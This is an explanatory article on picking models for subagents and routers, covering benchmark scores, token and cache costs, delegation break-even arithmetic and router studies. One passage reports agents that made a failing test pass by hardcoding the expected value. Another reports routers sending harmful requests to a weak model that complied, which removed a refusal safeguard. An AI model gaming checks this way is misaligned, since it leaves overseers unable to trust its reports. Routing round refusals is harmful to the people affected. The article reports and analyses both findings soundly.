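The result for the cheap pair is more dependable. Qwen3 Next with gpt-oss-120b scored within three points of the best pair at a twentieth of the cost, and DAPLab reports nearly the same figures. On BFCL, a test of calling software functions over several turns, Opus and Qwen3 Next tied at 70%, though Opus cost 32 times as much. On GPQA Diamond, the same two models were 24 points apart.

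Hua and colleagues also asked a language model to propose good combinations from descriptions of the models, which is close to what an orchestrator does when it relies on its own impressions. On GPQA, where the strongest model was the best choice, its pick was as good as the result of an exhaustive search. Its picks averaged 34% on HotpotQA, where the best pair scored 74%, and 44% on BFCL, where the best pair scored 70%. DAPLab identifies the model that made the picks as GPT-4.1, which was already old in 2026, so a current model might choose better.

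### The tested model and the served model

The model a provider runs may differ from the one that was tested. Several companies may serve the same downloadable model, and some, as with OpenRouter's free listings, may run it at a different numerical precision. Lower precision compresses the model, which makes it cheaper to run but can change its answers. The published score applies only if the provider is running the named model and any compression has done little harm.

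A more common difference is the effort setting. Many published scores for leading models were measured at maximum effort, while subagents often run at the default. Artificial Analysis also labels its Fable 5.1 entry "with fallback", so part of that score may come from an older model that took over flagged requests.

A score also depends on the harness. Artificial Analysis runs FrontierCode in its own harness, Stirrup, and Terminal-Bench in mini-swe-agent, without summarising earlier steps when the context gets long. A subagent in Claude Code has different tools and instructions. The setup can also differ between runs of the same benchmark. Surge AI, which created GDP.pdf, sends each model the original PDF, while Artificial Analysis sends extracted text and page images and uses a different judge. Artificial Analysis says that its scores and Surge AI's are not directly comparable.

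### A first filter and a small test

Public scores still work as a first filter, because large gaps tend to carry over from one test to another. In the AgentOpt data, GPQA tests science questions and BFCL tests function calls, yet their rankings of the nine models have a correlation of about 0.8. Opus and Kimi K2.5 are at or near the top of both, and Ministral is at or near the bottom. Using GPQA to discard the weakest third would have kept every model that did best on BFCL, but using it to pick a single winner would have meant paying for Opus with no gain over Qwen3 Next on BFCL.

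Filtering models by benchmark score works better when the test is closer to the task. For the contracts job, GDP.pdf and the guessing rate are more relevant than the total score. Artificial Analysis also publishes separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, and cautions that these too may not suit every use.

*AGENTPERF02-BP02 Implement task-appropriate model selection strategies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises developers to "treat leaderboard rankings as a starting shortlist, not as the decision." It recommends grouping tasks by difficulty, testing candidate models on examples that represent the developers' real work, and assigning each group the smallest model that is good enough. The same page recommends a testing tool that AWS sells, but a small test needs no special software.

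For the contracts job, a tester could take 30 old contracts whose notice periods are already known, including about six that have none. The tester would run each of three shortlisted models on all 30, with the harness and effort setting of the real job and the brief the orchestrator would write. They would then count correct answers, invented notice periods and false reports that a clause is missing, and note the total cost. Running everything three times and taking the majority answer would reduce the effect of one lucky or unlucky run.

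Thirty contracts are enough to reveal a large difference between two models. The tester counts only the contracts that one model got right and the other got wrong. If those split eight to one, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. If they split five to two, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance nearly half the time, and the cheaper model is the sensible choice unless its mistakes are worse.

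A tester with many candidates can start them all on ten contracts, drop the clear losers and continue with the rest. Hua and colleagues tried a similar method on HotpotQA. It found pairs that averaged 73.19%, about a point below the best, for $16.92 instead of the $51.90 it cost to run all 81 pairs in full. The tester can reuse the contracts and their answers whenever a new model comes out or a harness's default effort changes.

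## Token price and the cost of a finished task

Price lists give the cost of a token. Someone who needs the notice periods from 40 contracts cares about the cost of a correct list, which also depends on how many tokens the model uses, how often it fails and how much it costs to find and fix the failures.

A model with lower token prices can lose much of that advantage by using more tokens. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Amazon's Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price* reported that one run of Artificial Analysis's benchmarks cost about $662 on Amazon's Nova 2.0 Pro and $817 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nova cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, while Sonnet cost $3 and $15. If both models had used the same number of input and output tokens, Nova's run would have cost at most two-thirds as much as Sonnet's. It cost 81% as much, so Nova must have used more tokens.

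### Input, output and cached tokens

At each step, an agent's harness sends the model the whole conversation so far. Output tokens cost more than fresh input because the model generates them one at a time. Input that the model processed in an earlier step costs least because the provider caches the results and reuses them. Some developers, including Anthropic, also charge for writing new input to the cache.

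In early December 2026, Bien's *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents* listed Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens for fresh input, $5 for input written to the cache and $20 for output. Amazon's Ergo, a model with downloadable weights released on 1 December, costs $1 for input and $3 for output on Amazon's cloud, according to Gillin's *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (2026). Cached input costs $0.03 there, according to *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The calculations below assume that cached input on Opus costs a tenth of the fresh input price, or $0.40, the same ratio as OpenAI's pricing for GPT-5.

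Cached tokens are cheap to read, but an agent reads many of them. If every step adds *a* tokens to the conversation, then after *n* steps the agent has written *an* tokens to the cache and read *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens from it. The amount written grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the amount read grows roughly with its square. At the Opus prices above, the total cost of reading from the cache exceeds the total cost of writing to it after 26 steps.

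Real bills fit this pattern. Bien's agent, which turns a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary, made 19 calls to Opus for $1.04, half of it for cache writes. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that in longer coding sessions with Sonnet 4.5, cache reads were the largest expense in every phase.

A cache holds one model's intermediate calculations, which a different model can't use. Suppose a conversation on Opus has reached 200,000 tokens, and rereading it from the cache costs $0.08 per step. If the harness moves the whole conversation to Ergo, a cheaper model, Ergo has to read it uncached for $0.20, so the first step costs more than it would on Opus. Ergo then rereads the conversation for less than a cent per step, and its total cost is lower than Opus's by the third step.

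A subagent that starts from a short brief avoids most of this cost, though it may have to read files the orchestrator has already read. The orchestrator's cache can also expire while it waits. If the cache lasts five minutes and the subagent takes six, the orchestrator would have to write its 200,000 tokens to the Opus cache again, which would cost $1.00.

Delegation can also reduce caching costs. In Anthropic's simulated session, the subagent's short summary left the orchestrator with 5,680 fewer tokens to reread at each later step. Over 50 more steps on Opus, that would save about 11 cents, while reading the files once and writing the summary would cost less than 2 cents on Sonnet 5.5. An estimate of what a job would cost the orchestrator should therefore include rereading the material in later steps.

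### How much token use varies

Bai and colleagues measured how many tokens eight models used on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from software projects, each with the project's code and tests. Every model worked in the same harness, OpenHands, and attempted each issue four times, for 16,000 runs in total. On average, a task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code.

Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, on average. The models ranked in much the same order by token use on the 230 tasks that all eight solved, so the difference seems to come from how they work rather than from some models continuing on hard problems that others gave up on. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 opened and edited fewer files. Kimi-K2, Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder took more file actions, and about half of those actions were on files they had already viewed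 or edited.

The same model also used different numbers of tokens in repeated runs of the same task. The most expensive of its four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and the largest difference was thirtyfold. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, the model viewed and edited the same files again more often. Comparing two models' costs on a task therefore requires several runs of each.

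An orchestrator deciding whether to delegate needs to estimate a task's token use before the work starts, which is hard to do well. Experts had rated the tasks by how long a programmer would need, but 11% of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. When models predicted their own token use, the correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low. The predictions cost from under 6% of the task's cost for GPT-5.2 to more than twice the task's cost for Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

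*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that a cheap probe can predict the cost of a new coding task, and that describing the task more carefully greatly reduces token use in some cases. A longer description can therefore lower the total cost of a task.

Bai and colleagues tested only models released before 2026, so their ranking is of little use for choosing a model now. Their dollar figures for GPT-5 may also be too high, because they calculate cached input at a fifth of the normal price but quote OpenAI's price as a tenth. Neither problem affects their finding that token use varies widely between models and between runs.

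### When delegation pays

Suppose the orchestrator can do a job itself for *S*. Delegating costs *B* for the brief, *W* for the worker (the subagent that does the job) and *V* for checking the result. The worker succeeds with probability *p*. When it fails, the orchestrator does the job itself, at the full cost *S*. The expected cost of delegating is therefore

*B* + *W* + *V* + (1 − *p*)*S*.

This is less than *S* when

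*B* + *W* + *V* < *pS*.

The right-hand side is the average amount of direct work that delegation avoids. The rule assumes that the check catches every failure and never rejects good work, that the orchestrator always succeeds, and that a failed attempt leaves no damage to repair.

The table uses invented numbers: $1.00 for direct work, $0.05 for the brief, $0.10 for the worker and $0.10 for the check. In the last row, the check misses 30% of failures, and each missed failure costs $50.

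| Case | Brief, worker and check | Redoing failed work | Missed failures | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator does the job | | | | $1.00 |
| Worker succeeds 90% of the time, check catches every failure | $0.25 | $0.10 | $0.00 | $0.35 |
| Worker succeeds 20% of the time, check catches every failure | $0.25 | $0.80 | $0.00 | $1.05 |
| Worker succeeds 90% of the time, check misses 30% of failures | $0.25 | $0.07 | $1.50 | $1.82 |

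If the check is always right, delegation breaks even when the worker succeeds on a quarter of its jobs. A worker that fails on most jobs can still save money, because each failure adds only the cost of a cheap attempt and a check.

Missed failures change the result completely. If the check misses a share *m* of failures and each one costs *L*, the expected cost becomes

*B* + *W* + *V* + (1 − *p*)[(1 − *m*)*S* + *mL*].

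In the last row of the table, the worker's tokens account for 10 cents of the $1.82. Even a free worker would only reduce the total to $1.72, so searching a leaderboard for a cheaper model would waste effort. Delegation would save money if the check missed fewer than about 13% of failures, or if the worker succeeded more than about 95% of the time.

The calculation favours the orchestrator, though, because it assumes the orchestrator never makes a mistake. If the orchestrator made an unnoticed $50 mistake in more than about 1.8% of the jobs it did itself, delegation would be cheaper even with the leaky check. The choice therefore depends on how many additional serious mistakes get through when the cheaper model does the work.

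Some checks accept work that should fail. *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) describes a coding task designed so that honest work would leave a test failing. In 10 of 13 configurations, all using models from one family, the agent made the test pass by writing the expected value directly into the code. A harness that checked only whether the test passed would have accepted this. Because Mane designed the task to encourage cheating, the result isn't a failure rate for ordinary work, but it is a good reason not to let a worker control the test used to judge its work.

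A more thorough check costs more. If an expensive model has to read everything the worker read, delegation hasn't reduced the number of tokens the expensive model reads. Mane recommends giving the reviewer just the specification and the change to the code, which are usually much shorter than what the worker read. This works when someone can say in advance what a correct result looks like. For the contracts job, the subagent could quote the clause behind each notice period, which makes a wrong number easy to spot. A report that a contract has no such clause is harder to check without reading the contract.

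Human review can cost more than the tokens. At an invented wage of $60 an hour, a two-minute inspection costs $2.00, twice the cost of having the orchestrator do the whole job. Inspection affects the choice of model only if the cheaper model's work needs it and the more expensive model's doesn't, in which case it wipes out the saving. Bhavsar's *How to Reduce Agent Cost by Model Routing* makes the same point about a model that costs 80% less per call but fails three times as often or sends more work to reviewers. Bhavsar writes for Splunk, which sells software for monitoring agents, but the arithmetic is sound.

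### Amazon's Ergo against Opus 5.5

A simple way to combine price and reliability is to divide the average cost of an attempt by the share of attempts that succeed. In November, Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 69.47% accuracy and $4.83 per test, which comes to about $6.95 per correct answer.

Ergo suits this calculation because it is much cheaper than Opus 5.5 but fails more often. Amazon (2026) tested both on AI SWE, an internal set of software tasks from its own businesses. Ergo passed 65.4% on the first attempt and Opus 85.3%. AWS says Ergo completed the tasks at a tenth of the cost of Opus (The Rundown AI, *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, 2026).

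That comparison uses the average cost per task, whether or not the model passed. For Ergo it was $1.41. Amazon's announcement gives no dollar figure for Opus, but if Ergo's cost is "a tenth" of Opus's, Opus cost about $14 per task. Dividing by the pass rates gives about $2.16 per success for Ergo and $16.50 for Opus. Ergo's lower pass rate therefore raises its cost from about 10% of Opus's per task to about 13% per success.

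Ergo may not be ten times cheaper than Opus on other work. Its fresh input costs 25% as much as Opus's and its output 15% as much, so neither price alone explains the tenfold difference. Cached input might explain it, because Ergo's cached input costs 7.5% of the price assumed here for Opus, and most tokens in long coding tasks are cached input. Bien also ran a shorter podcast job once on each model. It cost between $0.21 and $0.35 on Ergo, or 20% to 34% of the cost on Opus, and Ergo found 20 verified links to Opus's 32.

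Retrying Ergo's failed tasks would help less than it would if attempts were independent, because a model that fails a task for lack of some ability will probably fail it again. In the study by Bai and colleagues, all eight models failed the same 100 tasks out of 500. If attempts were independent, two by Ergo would succeed 88% of the time, slightly more often than one by Opus, for about $1.90. Retries would probably also cost more than the average attempt, since failed tasks tended to use more tokens than solved ones. Retrying also requires a reliable check to identify which third of Ergo's results failed.

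Sending the failures to Opus is more promising. With *S* at about $14.10, *W* at $1.41 and *p* at 0.654, the break-even rule leaves about $7.80 per task for the brief and the check. Both would usually cost far less. Trying a cheap model first and sending its failures to a stronger one is called a cascade. If Opus can solve everything that Ergo can, its pass rate implies that it would solve about 58% of the tasks that Ergo fails.

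Pass rates also depend heavily on the type of task. Amazon reports that Ergo scored slightly higher than Opus on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, at 74.2% to 71.3%. On Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, Ergo passed 20.5% and Opus 60.1%. An orchestrator that estimated *p* from DeepSWE would badly overestimate Ergo's chance of passing a task that takes many hours.

### Developer time in a banking experiment

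The break-even rule covers one job at a time and leaves out the work of setting up the system. That work was central to a banking benchmark experiment described in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026). Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model because different models can fail in different ways on the same prompt. One configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar measured success on tasks set aside for the final test and the full cost of running the models at three budget settings.

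The 7% in the title is a share of inference cost (the cost of running the models) and excludes the developer's time. The method also requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. A benchmark provides this, but a bank might have to build it.

The setup is worthwhile only if the agent will do the job often enough. Suppose the frontier model costs $1.00 per task and adapting the instructions takes $2,000 of a developer's time, both invented figures. A model that costs 7% as much saves 93 cents per task, so it takes about 2,150 tasks to recover the $2,000. A bank that handles thousands of similar requests a day would recover it in about a day. For 40 contracts, the saving would be $37.20.

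## Routers that pick a model for each request

For each request, a router has to predict how well each model would answer and what the answer would cost. It then picks the model with the best balance of quality and cost.

### The routing formula

For a request *x*, the router picks the model *m* with the highest value of

*q*(*x*, *m*) − *λc*(*x*, *m*),

where *q* is the predicted quality of the model's answer, *c* is its predicted cost, and *λ* is the amount of quality the user will give up to save a dollar. Suppose *q* is the probability of a correct answer and *λ* is 2. The router then accepts a two-point drop in that probability to save one cent, so the user in effect values a correct answer at 50 cents. With *λ* at zero the router ignores cost, and with a very high *λ* it always picks the cheapest model. Not every paper uses *λ* this way. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart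 Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, multiply quality by it instead of cost, so a high *λ* there favours expensive models.

A leaderboard score is the average of *q* over a benchmark's questions. Ranking models by that average ignores *x*, so the same model ranks first for every request. The table shows the difference using invented numbers and *λ* = 2.

| Request | Model | Chance of a correct answer | Cost | Routing score |
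|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformat a list of dates | Cheap | 0.95 | $0.01 | 0.93 |
| Reformat a list of dates | Strong | 0.97 | $0.10 | 0.77 |
| Find out why a program freezes | Cheap | 0.40 | $0.01 | 0.38 |
| Find out why a program freezes | Strong | 0.85 | $0.10 | 0.65 |

The router sends the request about the dates to the cheap model and the one about the frozen program to the strong model. This costs 11 cents and gives an expected 1.80 correct answers out of two. On average, the strong model scores 0.91 and the cheap one 0.675, and the strong model still scores higher after cost is deducted. Someone who chose by averages would therefore use the strong model for both requests, paying 20 cents for an expected 1.82 correct answers.

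The strong model is worth its price when the extra quality per extra dollar is greater than *λ*. For the dates, 9 more cents buy 0.02 of quality, or about 0.2 per dollar. For the frozen program, the same 9 cents buy 0.45, or 5 per dollar. This rule differs from taking the cheapest model that meets a minimum score, even if the router predicts the scores separately for each request. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of two upgrades at the same price, one that raises a request's score from 0.79 to 0.80 and one that raises another's from 0.81 to 1.00. With a minimum of 0.80, the router pays for the first upgrade and skips the second, which gains 19 times as much.

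A router saves much money only if it can predict which requests the cheap model will get right. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that is right 90% of the time, an expensive one that is right 99% of the time, and a router that predicts 90% for the cheap model on every request. Those predictions are accurate on average but don't help the router decide which requests need the expensive model. To reach 98% accuracy overall, it would have to send about 89% of requests to the expensive model. Even if that model cost 25 times as much, the router would save only about 11% compared with always using the expensive model.

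Savings also shrink if the hard requests are long. At the same price difference, a router that sends 2% of requests to the expensive model cuts the bill by a factor of about 17. If each of those requests uses 100 times as many tokens as each of the others, the factor falls to about 1.5. Agent work is likely to be closer to the second case, because a hard coding task can run for many steps.

### How routers predict quality

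The simplest predictor is a set of written rules, such as squad's rule that sends code to one model and documentation to another. Rules cost almost nothing to run, but easily detected features can be poor guides to difficulty. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that "Is this contract valid?" is only four words long but may require legal expertise, while extracting every email address from a long document is easy.

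A router can be a classifier trained on examples to predict which model will do better. The best-known one is RouteLLM, from 2024. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2026) reports that RouteLLM's developers started with 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and added 120,000 synthetic ones. The classifier estimates the probability that a strong model's answer would beat a weak model's, and the request goes to the strong model if that probability is above a threshold. Routing of this kind halved calls to GPT-4 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and model prices and abilities have changed so much since that the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

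Other routers look up how each model did on similar past requests. To find those requests, they turn the new one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Avengers-Pro, a router from 2025, sorts past requests into 64 clusters and records each model's accuracy and cost in each cluster. It needs no neural-network training of its own.

A cascade uses a model's answer to determine whether to call a stronger, more expensive one. FrugalGPT, published in 2023, tries models in a fixed order, and a small trained scorer determines whether to accept each answer or try the next model. The paper reports matching GPT-4 at up to 98% lower cost, based on 2023 models and prices.

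The break-even rule for delegation also applies to a two-model cascade if you replace the worker's success rate with the share of answers the scorer accepts. A good scorer can also raise quality. Elbakoury and colleagues consider two models that are each right half the time, independently of each other. Any fixed mix of the two is right half the time, but a cascade with a perfect scorer is right 75% of the time, because the second model tries every question the first one got wrong.

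Real models' errors are not independent, so the gain is usually smaller. Suppose half the requests are easy, and the cheap model answers only those correctly. The strong model answers all the easy ones and a fifth of the hard ones correctly, so it is right 60% of the time overall. The cascade sends it only the hard requests, so the cascade is also right 60% of the time. It would reach 80% if the strong model were right on 60% of the requests it received.

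In *RLCascadeRouter*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the router call models in any order. After each answer, it either stops or calls a model it has not yet used, up to three in all. They train it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines the final answer's quality and the cost of all the calls. They don't have it predict quality first because better predictions don't always lead to better decisions. Suppose another call is worth 0.10 and stopping is worth 0. A router that estimates these values as −0.10 and 0 wrongly stops. A router that estimates them as 0.25 and 0.15 has a larger total error but correctly continues.

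A router in use gets feedback only on the model it picked. When it sends a request to an expensive model, there is no way to tell from that feedback whether a cheaper one would have done well enough, and a model that did badly on its first few requests might never be picked again. This is a contextual bandit problem, and the usual remedy is to try uncertain options occasionally. *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (Tsai and Tran, 2026) adds a bonus to a model's predicted reward when the prediction is uncertain. Tsai and Tran tested this on 36,497 stored requests with 11 models, giving the router only the result of each choice. Its average reward, which combines quality and cost, was about 0.60, compared with about 0.52 for always using the cheapest model. It cost a third as much as always taking the best-quality choice, but its answers were noticeably worse. The benchmark also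 supplied a score after every answer, which makes feedback easier to get than in real use.

### Choosing the length of the answer too

Most routers assign each model a single quality and a single cost for a given request. But a strong model can often give a good short answer for less than its usual price. *R2-Router* (Xue, Lou and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses a model and a length limit together, and adds an instruction such as "use at most 200 tokens" to the request. In the formula, *q*(*x*, *m*) becomes *q*(*x*, *m*, *b*), where *b* is the limit.

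To train R2-Router, Xue and colleagues collected answers from 15 open-weight models to 30,968 questions at 16 length settings, from 10 tokens up to no stated limit. A language model graded the answers. R2-Router reached an average quality of 0.8 out of 1 at a fifth to a quarter of the cost of other routers. Shorter answers alone don't explain the saving. When two rival routers were given a prompt asking for concise answers, they still matched the most accurate single model only at 68% and 70% of its cost, compared with 25% for R2-Router.

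That result is strong for single questions but probably carries over only partly to long agent sessions. Bai and colleagues found that rereading cached input was the largest expense in those sessions, and that limiting output would leave much of the bill unchanged.

### Routers against the best single model

Many router papers use their own models and questions, which makes their results hard to compare. For *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected about 400,000 scored answers from 33 models on 21 datasets and ran ten routing methods on them. They used 20 small models on 15 of the datasets to test whether routing could improve accuracy, and 13 leading models on 10 datasets to test whether it could also reduce cost. They compared the routers with choosing a model at random, with always using the model that had the best average score, and with a perfect router that picks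 the cheapest model that answered each question correctly.

Among the leading models, GPT-5 had the best average. The best routers beat it by up to 4% in relative terms, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several did no better than GPT-5 alone. OpenRouter's commercial router scored 24.7% lower, although it could choose GPT-5. OpenRouter sets its list of models itself, so the conditions weren't quite the same.

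Huang and colleagues later reran some of these routers on the same ten datasets, holding out 30% of the questions for testing. This table shows each method with the settings from their main comparison. RLCascadeRouter's setting ignores cost.

| Method | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 51.81 | $50.17 |
| GPT-5 for everything | 65.12 | $124.81 |
| HybridLLM | 65.12 | $124.97 |
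| FrugalGPT | 66.36 | $124.31 |
| GraphRouter | 66.37 | $125.88 |
| Avengers-Pro | 67.84 | $135.65 |
| RLCascadeRouter | 68.81 | $180.22 |

HybridLLM predicts how difficult each request is and chooses between GPT-5 and a cheaper model. It got exactly the same score as GPT-5 on every dataset at almost the same cost, so it must have sent nearly every request to GPT-5.

Two datasets account for 2.68 points of Avengers-Pro's 2.72-point lead. On SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, GPT-5 scored 16% in this setup, while Avengers-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 36%. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, Avengers-Pro gained nearly seven points. A simple rule that sent software issues to Gemini would have captured most of the benefit. Li and colleagues suspected something similar from their tests on small models. The leading routers scored about the same as each other and close to a rule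 that uses the best model for each dataset. Replacing the embedding model with a much weaker one also made little difference.

At its highest-scoring setting, RLCascadeRouter costs 44% more than GPT-5, but cheaper settings look better. One scores 67.29 for $85.41, which is 2.17 points higher than GPT-5 at 32% lower cost. Avengers-Pro costs $107.88 for a similar score. However, Huang and colleagues give their router a label for the dataset each question comes from. Much of the gain from routing comes from recognising the dataset, so the label helps considerably, and a router in ordinary use wouldn't have it. RLCascadeRouter's lead over Avengers-Pro is therefore weaker evidence than it looks in the table.

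Routers also have difficulty with new models. When Huang and colleagues replaced the three models that RLCascadeRouter used most, its average score was 53.97 without retraining and 60.61 with retraining.

All these routers fall well short of a perfect router, mostly because they often fail to pick the right model when only a few models have the correct answer. On 410 of the small-model test questions, or 11.9%, at most three of the 20 models were right. Avengers, which is related to Avengers-Pro, answered 24.6% of these correctly, and another leading router answered 23.2%. Picking a model at random would have got at most 15%. If at least one model answered each of these questions correctly, a perfect router would have scored about nine points higher than these two on the whole test from this group alone.

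No real router could close the whole gap, though. The perfect router chooses after seeing the results, so its score also includes lucky guesses. If 20 models guessed independently on a four-option question, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time.

In *RouterArena*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare complete routing products, each with its own set of models. Their test has 8,400 questions in 44 categories. They rate each question's difficulty by how many of 42 models answered it correctly, and call it hard if at most four did. They test nine open-source routers and three commercial ones, including GPT-5 with its built-in router. They measure accuracy, cost, delay, how often a router picks the cheapest model that answers correctly, and whether it picks the same model when a question is reworded or has typing errors added.

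RouterArena's main ranking combines accuracy with the logarithm of cost and gives accuracy ten times the weight. Under this formula, a router that is right 70% of the time at $1 per 1,000 requests ties with one that is right 71.5% of the time at $2. GPT-5 was more accurate than other routers but did not come first because it cost so much more. R2-Router led the ranking by the time its paper was accepted in 2026. Li and colleagues correctly object that a ranking like this can't separate a good router from a good set of models. It is still useful to someone buying a complete service, which includes both the router and the models.

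### Simple requests and unsafe ones

A router should save the most money on easy requests. Kassem and colleagues tested routers on questions that a weak model answers as well as a strong one, such as multiplying 61 by 18 or joining the words "apple" and "banana" in JavaScript. Three routers built with RouteLLM's methods sent between 92% and 100% of the simple code and maths questions to the strong model, GPT-4o. They had apparently learned to treat code and maths questions as hard regardless of their actual difficulty. Adding maths or programming keywords to requests about other subjects switched those requests to GPT-4o 98% of the time on average.

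But the same routers sent only 4%, 8% and 48% of harmful requests to GPT-4o and the rest to Mistral-7B, an older and much weaker model. Mistral complied with every harmful request. GPT-4o refused all the plainly worded ones, although it complied with 60% of those that used persuasive arguments. A router can therefore remove a safeguard that the user believes is in place.

Two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock did better on code, sending about 30% of the simple coding questions to the stronger model, but they still sent it 64% and 70% of the simple maths questions. The router for Anthropic's models sent only 10% of harmful requests to the stronger model, which matters less if the weaker model also refuses them. All these models are old, and the exact percentages will not hold for current routers. The problem may well persist, since a formula based only on quality and cost doesn't account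 for harm unless the quality score includes it.

An average can hide this kind of failure. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a cheap model that is right on 99% of requests but wrong on every question about a particular drug interaction. A router that sent every request to this model would meet a 99% accuracy target, but every patient who asked about that interaction would get a wrong answer. They recommend setting a separate minimum accuracy for each important group of requests, or always sending such requests to the strong model.

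### A router against random assignment

A router that sends half its requests to a cheap model will save money even if it picks them at random. *Auto Routing Benchmark*, LiteLLM's test of its own routers, includes a control for this. LiteLLM makes software that connects applications to many models. The test used 300 prompts and three Gemini models, and another developer's model compared each answer with one from the flagship, the most expensive Gemini. A win rate of 50% means no difference from the flagship.

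| Method | Win rate against the flagship | Correct answers out of 90 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship for everything | 50.0% | 82 | $9.32 |
| Semantic router, cheaper setting | 46.8% | 82 | $3.89 |
| Cheap model for everything | 43.7% | 81 | $0.25 |
| Complexity router, fitted | 41.5% | 71 | $3.89 |
| Random assignment | 39.2% | 68 | $3.78 |

The complexity router picks a model using written rules based on features such as code and signs of reasoning. The random assignment used each model exactly as often as the router did, but chose the prompts for each at random. The rules beat random assignment by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 4.8), so they may have added nothing. The cheap model alone did better than the rules at about a sixteenth of the cost. One reason is that the rules sent 97% of code prompts to the middle model, which cost 14 times as much as the cheap one and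 did worse. This finding is fairly credible because a vendor has little reason to invent a bad result for its own product.

LiteLLM's good result for its semantic router, which compares prompts with labelled examples, is less convincing. The router beat random assignment by 7.7 points, but the random assignment sent many prompts to the poor middle model. A fairer control would send the same share of prompts to the flagship as the router did, 38%, but pick them at random. If the rest went to the cheap model, the expected win rate would be 0.38 × 50% + 0.62 × 43.7%, or about 46.1%. The router reached 46.8%, so most of its advantage seems to come from avoiding the middle model rather than from matching prompts to models.

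### Whether users agree with the benchmarks

In *RouteJudge*, Lai, Hu and Ye (2026) object that benchmark labels allow only one right answer, while people asking for a translation or a piece of writing may have good reasons to prefer different answers. On their site, a user submits a request and a budget, and each router recommends a model. The two models with the most recommendations answer, the user votes without knowing which model wrote which answer, and the routers that recommended the winner get credit.

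By 8 June 2026 the site had 109 votes on 19 routers. A version of RouteLLM had the highest rating, and NIRT had the highest win rate, at 80%. Avengers-Pro, which did well in LLMRouterBench, won half its comparisons. HybridLLM won 18.18%, which could mean two wins out of 11. Even a router in all 109 comparisons would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Lai and colleagues call the results an initial snapshot, and there are too few votes to show that users and benchmarks disagree about routers.

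The voting method also gives a router no score when its model isn't among the two most recommended, so a router that alone found the best model would get no credit for it.

### One question and one step of a long task

Routers are easier to test on single questions because the answers don't depend on each other. LiteLLM had three models each answer 300 prompts once and stored the 900 answers. It could then test any router by looking up the stored answer from the model the router chose for each prompt, without generating new ones. LLMRouterBench works the same way on a larger scale.

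That shortcut fails for one step of a long task. If a subagent overlooks a file, the orchestrator makes different edits, the tests fail in a different place, and the later steps no longer match the stored run. With three models and ten steps, there are 59,049 possible sequences of choices, even before repeating any of them to allow for chance. A model's quality at a step also depends on which models handle the other steps. In the AgentOpt tests, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy as a solver depended heavily on its planner, so there was no single *q*(*x*, *m*) for a router to learn. Cost is just as hard to assign, because a cheap but incomplete summary may lead the orchestrator to spend more later.

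LLMRouterBench includes longer tasks, such as SWE-bench, but the router picks one model for the whole task. To test the choice of model at a single step, a tester could save the state of the work just before that step, try each candidate there, finish the task each time, and compare the results and total costs. Each comparison would require running the rest of the task once per candidate, and the result would apply only to that step and to the models used for the other steps.

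## How well models choose their own subagents

An orchestrator has to judge whether a piece of work is worth delegating, pick a model that can do it, and make good use of the result. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another. A model-selection skill helps mainly with picking the model.

### Knowing when to delegate

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Eval*, tested the first judgement on 166 office tasks, such as surveying research papers and turning the survey into a presentation. They wrote a reference plan for each task in advance. They judged that an orchestrator could do 77 of the tasks efficiently on its own but should delegate parts of the other 89, to run work in parallel or keep bulky material out of its context window.

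GPT-5.6 Sol started subagents on 93.5% of the 77 tasks that didn't need them. The researchers used their own judgement to separate these tasks from the other 89. Across the eight models tested, delegation generally raised costs. Most of the open-weight models solved more tasks in fewer steps when they delegated, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than when they worked alone. Only Kimi K3 improved its success rate, speed and cost, possibly helped by the harness, which its developer also made. The researchers' instructions included worked examples of delegation, which may have encouraged the models to delegate.

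Weak orchestrators are less reliable at delegation itself. *The Harness Effect* (2026) scores delegation reliability at about 0.85 for its two strongest models and between 0.42 and 0.45 for models in the fast tier.

### Picking the best-suited peer

*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well orchestrators pick a model when nobody has assigned roles in advance. Eleven models from seven developers took turns as orchestrator, with the other ten as peers. The orchestrator could do all the work itself or delegate up to ten times per task by sending a peer a written subtask, which was all the peer saw.

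The tasks were 133 general research questions from GAIA, 132 customer-service conversations from τ-bench, and 160 function-calling tasks from BFCL. Each of the 11 orchestrators ran every task under five information conditions, for a total of 23,375 runs.

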